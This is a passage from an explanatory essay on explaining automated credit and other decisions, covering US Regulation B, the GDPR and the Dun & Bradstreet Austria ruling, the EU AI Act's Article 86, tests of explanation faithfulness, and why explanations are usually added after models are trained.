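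The withdrawal did not change what lenders must do. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars are general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary remained in place, including the rule against ticking the closest reason. A lender still can't defend a false reason by blaming its software. But the withdrawal removed the bureau's warning about post-hoc explanations, and the commentary has no equivalent. A lender that relies on SHAP must still give accurate reasons, with less official guidance on how to show that they are accurate. It also faces less risk of enforcement by the bureau, although other federal regulators and the states can enforce the law.

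In 2026, the bureau changed other parts of Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a 22 April rule removed the "effects test", under which a seemingly neutral practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. The bureau now holds that the Act does not recognise such liability. A 1 May rule ended the collection of data on why lenders refuse small businesses. The bureau's summary of the two rules lists no change to the notices that refused applicants receive. The National Consumer Law Center reports that the April rule took effect on 21 July and that a lawsuit in Washington seeks to overturn it.

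These changes may still make explanations less useful. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in a letter that cites her credit history, and she realises that this factor puts young people at a disadvantage. Under the old effects test, she might have used the letter to begin a discrimination claim. If the April rule survives, that would be harder under the federal Act unless she could show that the lender treated her differently because of her age.

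### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about people well beyond credit. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

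Recital 71 lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have, but Article 22 does not mention explanations. One of the recital's examples of an automated decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Recitals form the preamble to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create rights by themselves. Article 15, which is binding, lets people ask a company what it is doing with their data. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, the answer must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

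Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that these provisions did not create a right to have a particular decision explained. They pointed out that lawmakers had put that right only in the recital, not in Article 22. The wording of Article 15 also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which govern what companies must tell people when obtaining their data, usually before there is any decision to explain. They therefore read "the logic involved" to mean how the system works in general.

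Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it, and that it should at least help them exercise their other rights, such as contesting a decision under Article 22. They also doubted that explaining a system could be separated from explaining its decisions, since someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can infer why it produced a particular result.

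The second argument is correct for the loan formula, which an applicant could work through by hand. It is less convincing for larger models, because a company would normally only summarize their logic. If the GDPR required only a general description, a lender could tell every applicant that it considers payment records, debts and credit history, and a refused applicant would still not know what had counted against her.

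### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question in a case that began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the assessment company had infringed the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by failing to explain adequately why it could not. But the legal standard was so vague that, when the customer tried to have the decision enforced, a second court did not know what the company had to provide and asked the Court of Justice.

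The resulting judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), interprets Article 15. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision. This is much closer to Selbst and Powles's position than to that of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi.

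The Court also requires more than American law in one important way. A letter that mentioned only "length of credit history" could satisfy Regulation B but probably not the Court, because the applicant would learn which fact the lender used but not how the lender used it. The American commentary is clearer, though, about which factors a lender must never leave out.

The Court held that handing over an algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Few people could understand thousands of decision trees or the weights of a neural network, even though these would be a complete and exact record of the model. The invented formula is a borderline case. Many applicants could follow it if they were also given the definitions of A, B and C and the cut-off of 50, but without these it would mean nothing to them. A lender could presumably provide the formula alongside an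 explanation, but not instead of one.

The Court considered that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not make it compulsory or specify which variations a company should describe. It is also unclear whether a different result means a different score or a different decision. A longer credit history would have given the refused applicant a lower score but the same refusal. A lender that sets its own cut-off can easily report both. A company like Dun & Bradstreet, which produces assessments for other businesses to act on, may not know its customers' cut-offs. It could tell someone how to get a better score but could not promise that any particular phone operator would accept it.

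Companies often object that such explanations would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

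This arrangement could help with checking explanations as well as protecting secrets. An authority that obtained the model could compare it with what the company told the applicant, which she can't do herself. Whether this happens will depend on the authority's technical skills and on someone bringing it a dispute. The Court of Justice doesn't decide the underlying dispute, so it left the national court to apply the ruling to Dun & Bradstreet. Other national courts facing the same question must also follow the ruling.

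### The AI Act's separate right

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in making a decision, and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It covers decisions based on the output of most systems that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or evaluate job applicants. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

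This right fills a gap in the GDPR by covering decisions that are not fully automated. If a loan officer reads a risk score and then decides for herself, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, but a refused applicant could still ask under Article 86 what part the score played. The applicant would ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system, even if another company built it. A bank that buys a model therefore needs enough information from its supplier to explain what the model contributed.

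The wording is otherwise open. "The role of the AI system" could mean only whether the score decided the matter or was one of several things the officer considered, not the reasons for the score. "The main elements of the decision" might include the applicant's debts, or might only be that the officer found the risk too high. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the more national courts read into the GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the less the article adds for fully automated decisions. Other EU or national laws can also create exceptions.

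The starting date of Article 86 has become uncertain. It was originally 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 gives individuals a right and doesn't set a technical requirement for these systems, which suggests that it could already apply. But the right exists only if the system counts as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it should wait until the rest of the high-risk rules apply. The uncertainty matters most to people refused by an official who used a score, since they may not be able to rely on the GDPR instead.

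### What the laws leave to the decision-maker

| Choice | Regulation B | GDPR after the 2025 ruling | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to explain | The principal reasons for the refusal | Which personal data the company used, and how | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Whether to cover how a factor counted | Optional | Required | Not specified |
| Whom to compare the applicant with | Two permitted averages, or a method with similar results | Open | Open |
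| How many reasons to give | No fixed number, but over four are unlikely to help | No fixed number, but the explanation must be concise | Not specified |

Regulation B comes closest to specifying a method, but it allows two baselines that can produce different reasons. None of the three requires the company to tell the applicant which comparison it made. None specifies how to measure an explanation's faithfulness, although Regulation B requires accurate reasons and the Court of Justice requires the principles "actually applied".

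There is a good case for leaving standards open. The commentary's two averaging methods work well for models that add up points, but they give unclear results even for a formula with a single multiplication. If the law had made either method compulsory, it would now require unsuitable explanations of many machine-learning models. The sample checklist caused a similar problem, because lenders treated it as a list to choose from when it was meant as an illustration. An open word like "meaningful" can also cover people with different needs, such as a phone customer who wants to correct an error and a job applicant who suspects discrimination. If the law set a fixed formula, companies would know exactly what to optimise and could design models whose official reasons looked harmless. An open standard lets a court reject an explanation that follows a formula but misleads its reader.

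The drawback of an open standard is that the company usually makes the choices the law leaves open, and its interests may be opposed to the applicant's. Some researchers think this is enough to make post-hoc explanations unreliable. The meaning of an open standard also takes a long time to settle. The GDPR had applied for almost seven years before the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires. That case was about €10 a month, and most people will not go to court over such a sum.

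Lawmakers could keep the standard open and still require companies to disclose the choices they make under it. A refusal letter could state whether it explains the score or the decision, and whether it compares the applicant with everyone who applied or with people who barely qualified. The comparison could be disclosed in one sentence, such as "We compared you with applicants we only just approved." The applicant could then see why the letter mentions her debts and not her credit history, and she could ask for the other comparison. The law could also require the lender to record how it checked its reasons against the model and to give that record to a regulator on request. These duties would let lenders use different methods but make it easier to notice when a lender had picked one because it produced convenient reasons.

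## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is good?

If the law made lenders record how they checked their explanations, the records would be only as useful as the checks. Researchers have devised many checks, some to measure whether an explanation matches the model and others to measure whether it helps people. An explanation can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### With experts, with volunteers or without people

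Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations into three levels. In the most demanding, called application-grounded, the intended users try the explanations in their real work. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of doctors who make diagnoses with a system's help while researchers compare their performance with a reasonable baseline. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), the benchmark is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task.

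Human-grounded tests use a simpler task, often with lay people. Researchers might ask volunteers to choose the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or to work out what change would alter the output.

Functionally grounded tests replace human judgement with a formal measure of an explanation's quality, such as the number of branches in a decision tree. They cost little to run, and they suit methods still under development or cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) points out that the measure is difficult to choose. A low number of branches is evidence of a good explanation only if someone has already shown that people understand small trees.

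In the refused applicant's case, an application-grounded test would follow real applicants after they received their letters and record how many found errors or later got a loan. In a human-grounded test, volunteers might read an invented application and a letter, then judge whether paying off the debts would be enough to get the loan. A functionally grounded test would compare the letter with the formula. A letter could pass this last test even if no applicant understands it. Volunteers could also do well in the human-grounded test with advice that real applicants can't follow because they need the money this week.

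Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a test should match the claim. Researchers have to test explanations with loan officers if they claim that the explanations help loan officers, but not if they claim only that a method is faithful. They often settle for less demanding levels of testing. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of language-processing models, found that application-grounded tests were rare because they take a lot of time and apply to only one use.

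### Scrambling the model

Tests of faithfulness have no known correct explanations to compare against. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that applies unit tests to attribution methods, notes that most existing measures therefore give only a rough idea of how one method compares with others.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a way to test explanation methods without knowing the correct explanation. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter most to a model's output. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that shows what the network learned should change as the weights are replaced. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, until each network had memorised more than 95% of the wrong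 labels, and compared their maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to mark whole regions of the image. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while it calculates the gradient, produced almost the same picture however many weights were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their pictures looked sensible because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model, produced strikingly similar ones. This could be dangerous in a hospital, because a map that stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses can't explain how the scans relate to the right ones.

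Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input had mixed results. After the weights in several layers were randomized, people could still make out the shape of a bird in the maps. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original attributions fell to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image stays visible in the map even when the network has learned nothing. Someone who judged the maps by eye could have accepted them as genuine.

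A regulator could run the same test on refusal letters by replacing the 5, 30 and 40 in the loan formula with random numbers. If the letters stayed the same, they could not be describing the formula. A lender that always ticked the same box on a checklist would fail. But passing the test doesn't show that an explanation depends on the model in the right way. A method that gave every feature a random number would also pass, because its output would change.

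The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate models to recognise each. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object for each trained model and gave a visibly different map for an untrained one. It therefore passed this version of the test, which gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient over Guided Backprop. Researchers still use the original test as a first check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found, as the classifier's designers hoped, that the maps changed a lot when the weights changed.

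### Deleting features, with and without retraining

Another common test deletes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output or accuracy falls. Chen and colleagues ran this test on the LendingClub loans. The test assumes that the model's output is still meaningful when features are missing, although its training data may not have included any such cases.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that removing pixels can sharply reduce a network's accuracy even when the remaining pixels hold much of the useful information. Their network was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, with the average colour. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%,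 so most of the fall must have come from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from lost information.

They therefore proposed removing the top-ranked pixels from every image and training new networks from scratch. If the ranking is good, even the new networks should do badly. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each combination. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did not beat random choice. Two similar methods did far better than chance. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other measures how much they vary.

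Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had deleted all the useless features, 75% of the total, and started on the informative ones.

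But retraining changes the model being tested. If people with high debts nearly always have many credit cards, a model retrained without the debts can predict just as well from the cards. An explanation that correctly named the debts would then score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they measure accuracy at several levels of deletion to help detect repeated information. Even so, the test is closer to measuring what information the data contain than what the original model uses, and the lender used the original model to refuse the applicant.

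### Why the tests disagree

The plain gradient passes the scrambling test but does worse than chance after retraining. A version of SHAP for neural networks has a similarly mixed record. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that its attributions changed, as they should, when the weights were randomized. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested DeepSHAP, which is the same method or very close to it, by deleting pixels from small images and retraining. Accuracy did not drop until the top-ranked 70% of pixels had been removed. Mathematically elegant methods also need testing. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that Integrated Gradients satisfies axioms such as completeness but still does badly after retraining.

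These results are several years old and come from image classifiers, where neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so they are weak evidence about how well SHAP works on a loan model. But tests of explanations still disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites research by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular measures of faithfulness correlated weakly, so the best method on one measure was often the worst on another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they conflict.

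Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain where the conflicts come from. Two of the measures they examine apply to explanations that name a few features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when someone removes the named features, so a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when someone keeps only the named features, so a small fall is good. Suppose the lender's letter may name two reasons, and removing a feature means setting it to 0:

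| Reasons in the letter | Fall in risk when these are removed | Fall in risk when only these are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and high debts | 45 | 30 |
| Missed payment and short credit history | 75 | 40 |
| High debts and short credit history | 70 | 45 |

Of the three letters, the one that names the missed payment and the debts scores worst on comprehensiveness and best on sufficiency. The scores contain no measurement error, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

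Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in a common form. Each one requires choosing which altered cases to compare with the real one, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that all eight rest on the idea that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour. But a list of reasons leaves that claim unclear. "You missed a payment and your credit history is short" could mean that the score depended heavily on those two facts, or that they were enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests something like the first claim, which is true of the applicant's score. The second claim is false, because someone with only those two problems has a risk of 45 and gets the loan.

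This diagnosis is more useful than the advice to run several tests, because a lender that ran eight could publish the one that made its letters look best, and an average of all eight would not measure anything in particular. The lender should choose a test based on what the letter claims. Shanklin and colleagues think that the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purposes can each justify part of that choice.

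Their main example is a procedure for writing American refusal notices, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors that the lender can describe to an applicant. It then calculates each factor's Shapley value against an approved reference applicant and names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores best on one measure of faithfulness. A notice scores higher if the predicted risk tends to fall further when more of its named factors take the reference applicant's values.

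The bank's researchers use the log-odds of default, but the loan formula's points can illustrate the method. If the reference applicant has no problems, the debts have the smallest Shapley value, so a letter with two reasons would list the credit history and the missed payment but not the debts. This letter scores best on comprehensiveness. But the notice is supposed to give the reasons for a refusal, and the debts were essential to the refusal, so sufficiency seems the better test here.

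### When the explainer has something to hide

The tests so far assume that the developer wants to know whether an explanation is good. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can build a biased model whose bias LIME and SHAP don't reveal. These methods run the model on altered cases, many of which are unlike any real person. A developer can therefore make the model discriminate against real applicants but not in the artificial cases. For example, a lender could refuse every real applicant under 25 but score impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history, by their payment records. The explanations would then tend to name payment records, although age decided every real case.

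*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging or scientific research, from adversarial ones, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give one that she can't contest. The paper argues that the bank doesn't need to cheat to do this, because post-hoc methods offer many explanations to choose from.

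The bank can choose the explanation method and its settings, the model itself, and often the reference cases. Bordt and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. On diabetes data, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have different SHAP values even for a patient on whom they agreed. On records of German loan applicants, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another.

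An outside examiner could try to police these choices, but she would need to run the model to check whether the explanations were related to it at all. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test it directly, for example by comparing its refusal rates for men and women. Even with full access to the code and training data, she could not determine which of several consistent explanations was correct, because a complicated model has no single correct explanation.

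This is a strong argument against letting a company choose its explanation freely and then treating it as evidence of good behaviour, because a lender that discriminates is unlikely to pick a method that reveals this. But parts of the argument are overstated.

Direct testing can't replace an explanation for everyone. Refusal rates might show that the lender treats young applicants badly, but an applicant couldn't learn from them that her file wrongly records a missed payment. She can't run the model either, so a true but selective explanation may be much better for her than none.

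Some explanations can be contested even when several are possible. If the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with lower debts, an examiner can check that by running the model once. The lender may still have picked the most convenient of several true statements, but it risks being caught if it makes a false one. A regulator could also limit the lender's choice by fixing the reference group in advance, so that the lender can't pick it after seeing the results. The lender could still influence the results through its choice of model.

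The problem also arises without post-hoc methods. With the fully readable loan formula, the lender still decides whether to mention the missed payment or the debts. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they know of no research that tests this in an adversarial setting. They also show what companies could do but don't measure how often companies do it. The interests of lender and applicant can overlap too, since a bank earns money by lending to people who repay and may want a refused applicant to come back with lower debts.

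### What people do with explanations

Even a faithful explanation from an honest provider may not improve decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

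For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people online and randomly assigned them to five groups of about 250. In four groups, the model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its complete formula or only its output. The fifth group had no model. After practising on ten apartments, participants judged twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

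People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though copying its predictions would have made them more accurate. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. Seeing the formula made people worse at catching this mistake, and their own estimates stayed closer to the bad prediction than those of people who couldn't see it.

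A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, produced nearly the same results. In a later experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, and the difference between people shown the formula and people shown a black box almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who had a formula to read were overloaded and failed to notice the unusual apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight features and their weights made the largest errors on ordinary apartments, which fits this account, but the researchers had not set out to test for that pattern.

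On ordinary apartments, though, people with any model were clearly more accurate than people without one, and the short formula helped them understand the model. A bank could apply the two remedies by asking loan officers to judge each application before they see the score, and by flagging unusual applications.

These experiments tested a visible formula, not a post-hoc explanation. The participants were lay people paid a flat $2.50. The harmful effect on whether they followed the model appeared for one very strange apartment. Experts may do better, but they also make mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

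In the apartment experiments, people got better at predicting the model's output without making better decisions. Prediction is a typical human-grounded task, so this result also raises doubts about the cheaper levels of testing. Buçinca and colleagues examined this directly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), with two online experiments and a think-aloud study. People's performance on artificial tasks, such as predicting a system's decision, did not predict how well they would do when they made real decisions with its help. Neither did their ratings of trust and preference. A lender that chose its letters by asking customers which they liked best could easily choose less useful ones.

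### Explanation cards

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that companies attach a card to each explanation, with information about how far it holds and instructions for reading it. Companies would then have to work out and disclose the limits of a method, which readers currently have to know for themselves.

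One way to judge an explanation is to start with what people would naturally assume from it. Suppose a bank tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she needs $14,000 to get a loan. She will probably assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still apply in two years, when she has saved the money and turned 34. She may also assume that similar applicants would receive similar advice. All of these assumptions can be false for a complicated model, even if $14,000 would have been enough on the day she applied.

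A card lists which of these assumptions are safe. Günther and colleagues made one for a decision tree they trained on German credit records. The advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. This advice also holds for any larger sum, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependents might. Similar applicants under 26.5 years old get the same advice.

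The proposal rests on their earlier mathematical definition, under which an explanation is informative if it rules out enough possible models to leave a simpler group. They prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it stays valid throughout some region around the recommended case, or the same change works for everyone in some region around the applicant. The region might be tiny, in which case the card would show that the advice is practically useless.

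For the invented loan formula, a card could read: "We would have approved you if your debts had been no more than 40% of your income, whatever your payment record and credit history. A longer credit history would not have been enough." Both sentences are true, and the first applies to everyone the lender refuses.

Cards for SHAP are harder to write. In one example, a doctor sees that a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, while older patients have higher values. She might conclude that the model would predict a greater risk if this patient were older, but that may be wrong because a change in age can also alter the SHAP values of the other features. The card therefore shows the values for the 50 most similar patients, with two lines that mark how much the prediction changes when only age changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the SHAP values to predict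 the effect of age. Günther and colleagues accept that this card is more technical than the loan card and hope for a simpler design.

They also suggest that cards could help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Article 13 requires the providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output. A bank could then use the supplier's card to write the explanation it owes an applicant under Article 86.

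Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg worked on both this proposal and the 2022 paper on opposed interests, and that paper's objection applies here too. The company writes the card and can still choose which counterfactual to put on it. But an examiner who can run the model can check the card's claims. If the bank states that any savings above 100 Deutschmarks are enough, one counterexample proves it wrong. A bare SHAP value of 25 is much harder to dispute. The loan card covers changes in the applicant's life but not changes in the bank's model, so it would need an expiry date or a promise from the bank to honour it after retraining.

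Günther and colleagues leave testing the cards on people to future research. The apartment experiments are a good reason to run those tests before any regulator requires the cards. A card gives the applicant more to read, and in those experiments people with more to read were more likely to miss what mattered.

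## Why is explanation usually added after the model is built?

Explanation cards, and most of the methods they would accompany, describe a model that somebody has already trained. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations, including a company that helped financial institutions explain their credit models. The company let data scientists train a model "to the desired accuracy". Risk analysts then stress-tested it and decision-makers vetted its outputs before the company calculated Shapley values. The analysts reviewed these values before launch, so they could still have stopped the model if an explanation alarmed them, but the data scientists had already chosen its form.

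Explanation is usually added after the model is built, probably for several reasons. There is good evidence for some of them, but little more than a plausible incentive for others.

### Accuracy has a number

Training requires a number to minimise, and for most models it is the average prediction error:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ)

Here f is a candidate model, zᵢ is one of n past cases with its outcome, and Loss measures how badly f predicts that outcome. A lender with records of past loans has everything it needs to start. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a general form for training an interpretable model instead:

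minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + w × Penalty(f), subject to Constraint(f)

Before training, someone has to decide what the penalty counts, what the constraint forbids, and what value to give the weight w, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a lower penalty.

These choices can affect who gets a loan. Suppose all eight kinds of applicant in the loan example are equally common, they default exactly as often as the formula predicts, and the loss is the squared error. If the penalty counts the terms in the formula, a moderate weight removes 5A, and refitting gives 11.7 + 30C + 43.3AB. If the penalty counts multiplications, because people find them hard to follow, a large enough weight removes AB, and the best remaining formula is 25A + 20B + 30C. With the cut-off still at 50, the results are:

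| Applicant's problems | Original formula | Fewer terms | No multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, short history | 45, approved | 41.7, approved | 55, refused |
| High debts, short history | 40, approved | 41.7, approved | 50, refused |
| Missed payment, high debts | 55, refused | 55, refused | 45, approved |
| All three | 85, refused | 85, refused | 75, refused |

Both penalties are reasonable measures of simplicity. One leaves every decision unchanged, and the other reverses three of them.

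*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) identifies standard training as the root cause of the problems with post-hoc methods, because it optimises for prediction and creates nothing tied to the prediction that explanations can draw on. The lack of an agreed measure of explanation may not be the reason training leaves it out, since accuracy has no single agreed measure either. Rudin and colleagues list a dozen measures of performance and argue that developers should likewise choose a measure of interpretability that suits their field. Building explanation into a model is not a new idea. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) connects recent attempts to change the training objective or the model's structure with earlier work on networks that had only one hidden layer.

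Developers could choose a measure of interpretability and optimise the model for it, but this takes more work. They can calculate prediction error from data they already hold, whereas they have to ask people whether the measure matches what they understand. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may need several rounds of revision with experts in the field. The optimisation can also be computationally hard. Building an interpretable model invariably exposes faults in the data, and fixing them improves the model but delays its launch.

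There is some direct evidence that aims without a measure get lower priority than aims that have one. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, studied requirements engineering, the part of software development that decides what a system must do. They asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to write explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature while thinking aloud. Participants often gave explainability a lower priority than performance or safety, especially when brainstorming. They were unsure how to make the requirements measurable when writing them down. When they checked the finished document, they often discussed whether the wording was clear rather than whether the explanations would help anyone. These are preliminary results from an exercise at one company, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how common it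 is.

Better procedures might help, but *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) reports that there is no standard way to find out what explanations users need. It cites a review of 30 proposed practices, which concluded that most proposed solutions had not been evaluated in real projects.

### Tools that need only the outputs

Once a model exists, a developer can produce explanations of it with little effort. LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs, so a bank can use them without changing how the model is trained. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that such tools tend to come ready to use, with only a handful of settings. Developers usually have to engineer a built-in explainer for one field, and they cannot add it to a system already in use. According to *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (2021), researchers and practitioners first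 responded to the demand for explanations by keeping deep learning and "patching up" the models afterwards. One prominent approach was to train a decision tree to imitate a neural network and take the explanations from the tree.

Convenience influences which tool people use. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing their method. The most common was ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%), followed by popularity (47.1%). Only 29.4% cited rigorous research. Nearly a quarter either had not checked whether the explanations were correct or had assumed so because they looked as expected.

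This is weaker evidence about why people explain late, because the question was why they had chosen one method over another. The sample is also small, and seven in ten respondents were academics. People who found the tools useful may have been more willing to take part. The researchers received 43 responses but left out nine people who had used only interpretable models. That was sensible for questions about post-hoc tools, but the main percentages therefore do not measure how common post-hoc explanation is.

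Other surveys suggest that explaining a model after it is built is very common. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of those using AI applied some explanation method. The most popular were rankings of feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). All 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* used methods that alter a model's inputs and observe its outputs. Seven of them had worked on projects where explainability was a main requirement from the start, yet they too relied on tools for explaining a finished model. Eleven of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals.

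Many of these interviewees also thought that building explanation into a model tends to reduce its performance. Rudin and colleagues deny any general trade-off, but anyone who believes in one would still have a reason to train for accuracy first.

Adding explanations after a model is built is easy to start but can be hard to do well. An insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow to be practical, and it mostly returned outliers who had influenced everyone's premiums but were unlike the other customers.

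*Does Explainable Machine Learning Uncover the Black Box in Vision Applications?* (2021) gives a different history, attributing the practice to the view that only dangerous errors call for explanation. Mistakes matter little in many uses of computer vision, such as recognising objects in photographs on the web, so black-box models spread there, and people came to explain models after training them. This is plausible but hard to test, and it doesn't account for credit decisions, where refused applicants had a legal right to reasons decades before deep learning.

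### Who builds the model and who answers for it

A lender that buys a finished model has no say in how the supplier trained it, so it can only explain the model afterwards, unless the supplier has already made it explainable. The Bank of England found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications at the firms it surveyed, up from 17% two years earlier, and 65% of those used in human resources. Only 34% of firms claimed to understand the AI they used completely, while 46% claimed a partial understanding, largely because of bought models. This is good evidence that the constraint is widespread, at least in British finance, but it doesn't show whether suppliers would have planned for explanation if their customers had asked.

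Responsibility is also divided inside firms. In the same survey, 72% of firms held executives accountable for AI applications, 64% held developers and data scientists accountable, and 57% the business areas that used the applications. Most firms named at least three accountable people or bodies. A data scientist whose job is to make the model accurate may never meet the person who has to defend a refusal.

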